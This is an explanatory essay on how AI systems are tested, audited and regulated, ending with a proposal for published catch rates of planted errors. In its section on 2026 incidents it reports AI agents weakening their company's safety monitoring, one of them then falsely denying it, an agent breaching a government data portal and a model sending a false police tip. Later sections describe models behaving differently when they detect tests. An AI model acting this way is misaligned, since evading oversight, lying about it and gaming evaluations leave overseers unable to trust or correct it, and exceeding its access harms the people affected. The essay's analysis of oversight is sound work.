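Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither depends on fees from the companies it tests. Both institutions choose their own tests. But the UK institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and relies on companies to cooperate.

In 2024 the two institutes, under their earlier names, jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biological and cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked. These subjects make sense for a government worried about national security, but a hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant would learn little from the report about how often the model makes medical mistakes. The institutes published it four weeks after Anthropic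 released the model, so the first customers had to decide without it.

The US government has since sought earlier access to more models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which companies would give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) describes this as a voluntary collaboration, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

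The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The government can therefore act on a bad test result, but outsiders can't tell what counts as one. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secret testing may keep a dangerous model off the market, but it can't help buyers choose between the models that pass.

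### Conformity assessment in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers to show that a high-risk system meets legal requirements before they sell it, a procedure called conformity assessment. For most of the uses the Act lists, including software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, the developer checks its own system, prepares technical documents and signs a declaration that the system complies. The Act calls this internal control.

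Outside checks apply mainly to some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and to many products that contain AI and already needed outside approval under other laws, such as medical devices. These need approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has authorised to carry out assessments. The developer chooses and pays the notified body, as TRUSTe's clients chose and paid TRUSTe. But the authority can withdraw the body's authorisation, which gives the body a reason to be strict that TRUSTe lacked.

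Authorities can later check a declaration of conformity by demanding the documents, and they can order a system off the market and impose fines. But they have to suspect a problem first, and rejected job applicants rarely know enough to complain.

The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and overseers must be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Developers have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but they don't have to measure how many of its errors the overseers catch.

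That omission matters because formal oversight can exist without reducing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It warns that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So a company that sells hiring software in Europe doesn't yet have to complete even the self-assessment.

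### State laws and the incidents of 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, so a company can rely on its own assessments, but it can be fined up to $1 million for making false statements about them.

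Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours.

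California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries after the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, harm on a catastrophic scale, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. It would not cover an AI legal assistant that gives 10,000 people bad advice about their leases.

Several failures that became public in 2026 probably also fell outside it. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of the breach until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

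In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked it as spam. They said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the mistake. In October, Anthropic published a wider account of actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

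Fortune reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. Later that month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of these agents then falsely denied having done so. The denial comes closer to the deception that California's law covers, but the company would have to report it only if it made a catastrophe materially more likely.

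In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the developer learned of the failure before the organisation its agent had affected, and the public learned last. Both companies deserve some credit for publishing embarrassing failures. But the published cases don't show how often such failures happen, because outsiders can't tell how thoroughly a company searched its logs or what it left out. A company that searches carefully may look worse than one that hardly searches, because it will probably find more failures to report.

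Public registers have a similar weakness. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects cases largely from news reports, so it contains few errors that victims never noticed. A register can show that a kind of failure happens, but it is a poor guide to how common that failure is. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, so failures that nobody has found will still go unreported.

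### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few experts to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. They act on the agency's behalf while staying on the company's payroll.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

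A 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that important information had not reached the FAA. For instance, the cockpit was supposed to show an alert when the aircraft's two sensors of this kind disagreed. Boeing learned in 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the aircraft, but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash. The report also cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

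These Boeing employees had all the access an inspector could need, but their careers depended on the company they were inspecting. Their case suggests that employee-like access alone may not make evaluators effective. METR's staff are in a better position, because they work for another organisation and publish under its name. Evaluators whose employer depends on the AI company's fees would be in a position closer to that of the Boeing employees.

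AI errors can be harder to notice than plane crashes, so AI may need stricter checks than its accident record suggests. Investigators found the fault in the 737 MAX because two aircraft crashed, and regulators then grounded the fleet. If a diagnostic tool misses one tumour in 200, more people may die without anyone seeing a pattern.

After the crashes, Congress let the FAA keep delegating work but required it to approve the people who act on its behalf. The agency still didn't have enough experts to do everything itself. Governments that want to check AI systems have the same shortage.

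### Private auditors and Amodei's plan

One answer to that shortage is to create a profession of private auditors under public supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions, because a test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere.

One scheme grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. As of January 2026, the best practice had reached only this level. The second level requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

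Brundage and colleagues want to keep auditors honest by having them disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation for bad work. It would be modeled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal, in which an auditor approved misleading accounts.

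That precedent is only partly encouraging, since companies still choose and pay their financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems and would gain business from the proposal. That is a reason to look closely at the parts about supervising auditors, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

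AI companies have so far accepted outside checks only voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as an instruction to "police yourselves".

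In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now calls for legislation. His outline from November combines risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with two kinds of limit on the speed of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the outline includes a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases, which would give a bad result consequences that the developer could not simply overrule.

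David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

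The objection has some force, because a $2 million audit is negligible for a company with $10 billion in revenue and unaffordable for one with $1 million. But it applies to a fixed cost for every company, not to outside testing itself. A law could limit the most expensive audits to the largest developers, or charge sellers in proportion to their revenue. VandeHei and Allen also note the counterargument that small models anyone can download and modify may have few safeguards.

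Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Liability costs a careful start-up little, but it is a weak substitute for testing when victims rarely notice the harm. Test results could also help victims prove their case.

Critics of the industry distrust the plan for other reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote after Amodei's first essay that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A company's self-interest is a good reason to have someone else write the details, but it doesn't show that testing is a bad idea. By early December, Congress had not passed such a law.

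### Obstacles to measuring reliability

Any of these checkers would need a way to measure reliability, but there is no agreed general measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. It is also hard to tell whether a model with good scores is well behaved or has merely learned to do well on the tests.

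As a first step, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one and publish the result. This would at least stop companies from relying on vague assurances, but they could still choose modest claims that are easy to defend.

Ordinary reliability is easier to measure than the risk of losing control, if the task is narrow. Experts can agree on whether an invoice has the right total or whether a cited court case exists. Pooling customers' records also helps, because it can establish lower failure rates than any single customer could. By the 3/*n* rule, 300,000 graded uses without a failure would rule out failure rates above one in 100,000. Reliability is hardest to measure for broad advice, because experts disagree about what is right.

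Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A model that is reliable in tests but not in real work would then pass. Evaluators can make tests look like real work or check a sample of real work, but both require access that an outsider with an ordinary account doesn't have.

External tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing can be judged separately from that interest.

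Brundage and colleagues warn that updates after release can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. They would also combine occasional thorough audits with software that continuously monitors the product's behaviour.

Few people can check AI systems well, and the companies being checked can usually pay them more. Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would ease the shortage, because less experienced teams could run tests that experts had designed.

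### A published catch rate

Measuring an oversight interface's catch rate, the share of planted errors that its users catch, would avoid several of these obstacles. The law could require every seller of such an interface to publish this rate, and require a checker the seller does not choose to measure it.

Airports already do something similar. Many X-ray machines occasionally insert an image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. Outsiders also test the screeners. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake weapons and explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and the government soon replaced the acting head of the screening agency.

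For a coding agent, the checker might recruit 400 people who resemble the product's customers. Each would do two hours of ordinary work on a copy of a real project, during which one approval prompt would show a harmful command. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands worked much like this, but the company designed it itself, and no rival has published a figure to compare with its 13.6%.

If users catch a share *k* of *n* planted errors, the margin of error is about

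1.96 × √(*k*(1 − *k*)/*n*).

With 400 testers and a 50% catch rate for planted errors, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to separate a good interface from a bad one. Checkers can plant as many errors as they need instead of waiting for rare failures. Planted errors also work where nobody can recognise real ones. To test hiring software, for example, a checker can insert an excellent application with an unjustified rejection and see whether the recruiter objects.

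An interface could get a high catch rate by frightening people into refusing everything, so the checker should also publish how often users refuse sound actions. The checker needs the agent's actual error rate too, as two hypothetical products show.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 60% | 10% |
| Sound actions refused | 3% | 1% |
| *d′* | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Harmful errors by the agent, per 10,000 actions | 100 | 20 |
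| Harmful errors that get through, per 10,000 actions | 40 | 18 |

Product A has the better interface, but Product B is safer because its agent makes fewer mistakes. A buyer who looked only at the catch rate would choose A.

The checker can also use the catch rate to estimate the number of real errors. Suppose that in every 10,000 actions, A's customers refuse 60 that experts later confirm were harmful. If they catch 60% of errors, there must have been about 60 / 0.6 = 100, of which 40 got through. Software engineers have long used this method, known as error seeding, to estimate how many faults remain in a program. It works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones, so the checker should base them on failures recorded in incident reports and companies' logs.

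Paying 400 testers $50 an hour for two hours would cost $40,000. If designing and supervising the test doubled that, and the checker repeated it six times a year to keep up with new versions, the annual cost would be $480,000 per product. A start-up with $1 million in revenue could not afford that. But if all sellers had a combined revenue of $50 billion, a 0.02% levy paid into a shared fund would raise $10 million, enough for about 20 products, and the start-up would pay only $200. The fund could then assign checkers at random, so that no seller paid or chose its own checker.

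The test has drawbacks besides its cost. Planted errors must never cause real damage, so the checker would have to use copies of real projects or change only the displayed text. Testers in an unfamiliar project may also be less careful than people protecting their own files, or more careful because they know someone is watching. The published figure would therefore be better for comparing products than for predicting what happens in a particular office.

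Companies would try to raise their catch rates without improving oversight. A product might recognise the checker's accounts and show them clearer warnings, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected an official test. To prevent this, the checker could use ordinary customers' accounts, with their consent. A company might also train users to notice the kinds of error that appeared in the last test. The checker could make that less rewarding by using new kinds of error in each test, but results would then be harder to compare from year to year.

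A seller could also avoid the rule by removing its approval prompts, since there would then be no catch rate to measure. The checker should therefore count all planted errors stopped by either a person or an automated check. Some sellers would then replace human approval with software, and if the software stopped more errors, as Anthropic's did, customers would be better off.

Publication might not change much at first, because few people would read the figures before choosing a chatbot. Large corporate buyers and insurers would have more reason to read them, and a company that learned its users miss most errors could no longer keep that to itself. A regulator could go further and set a minimum catch rate, but that would give sellers a much stronger reason to cheat on the test.
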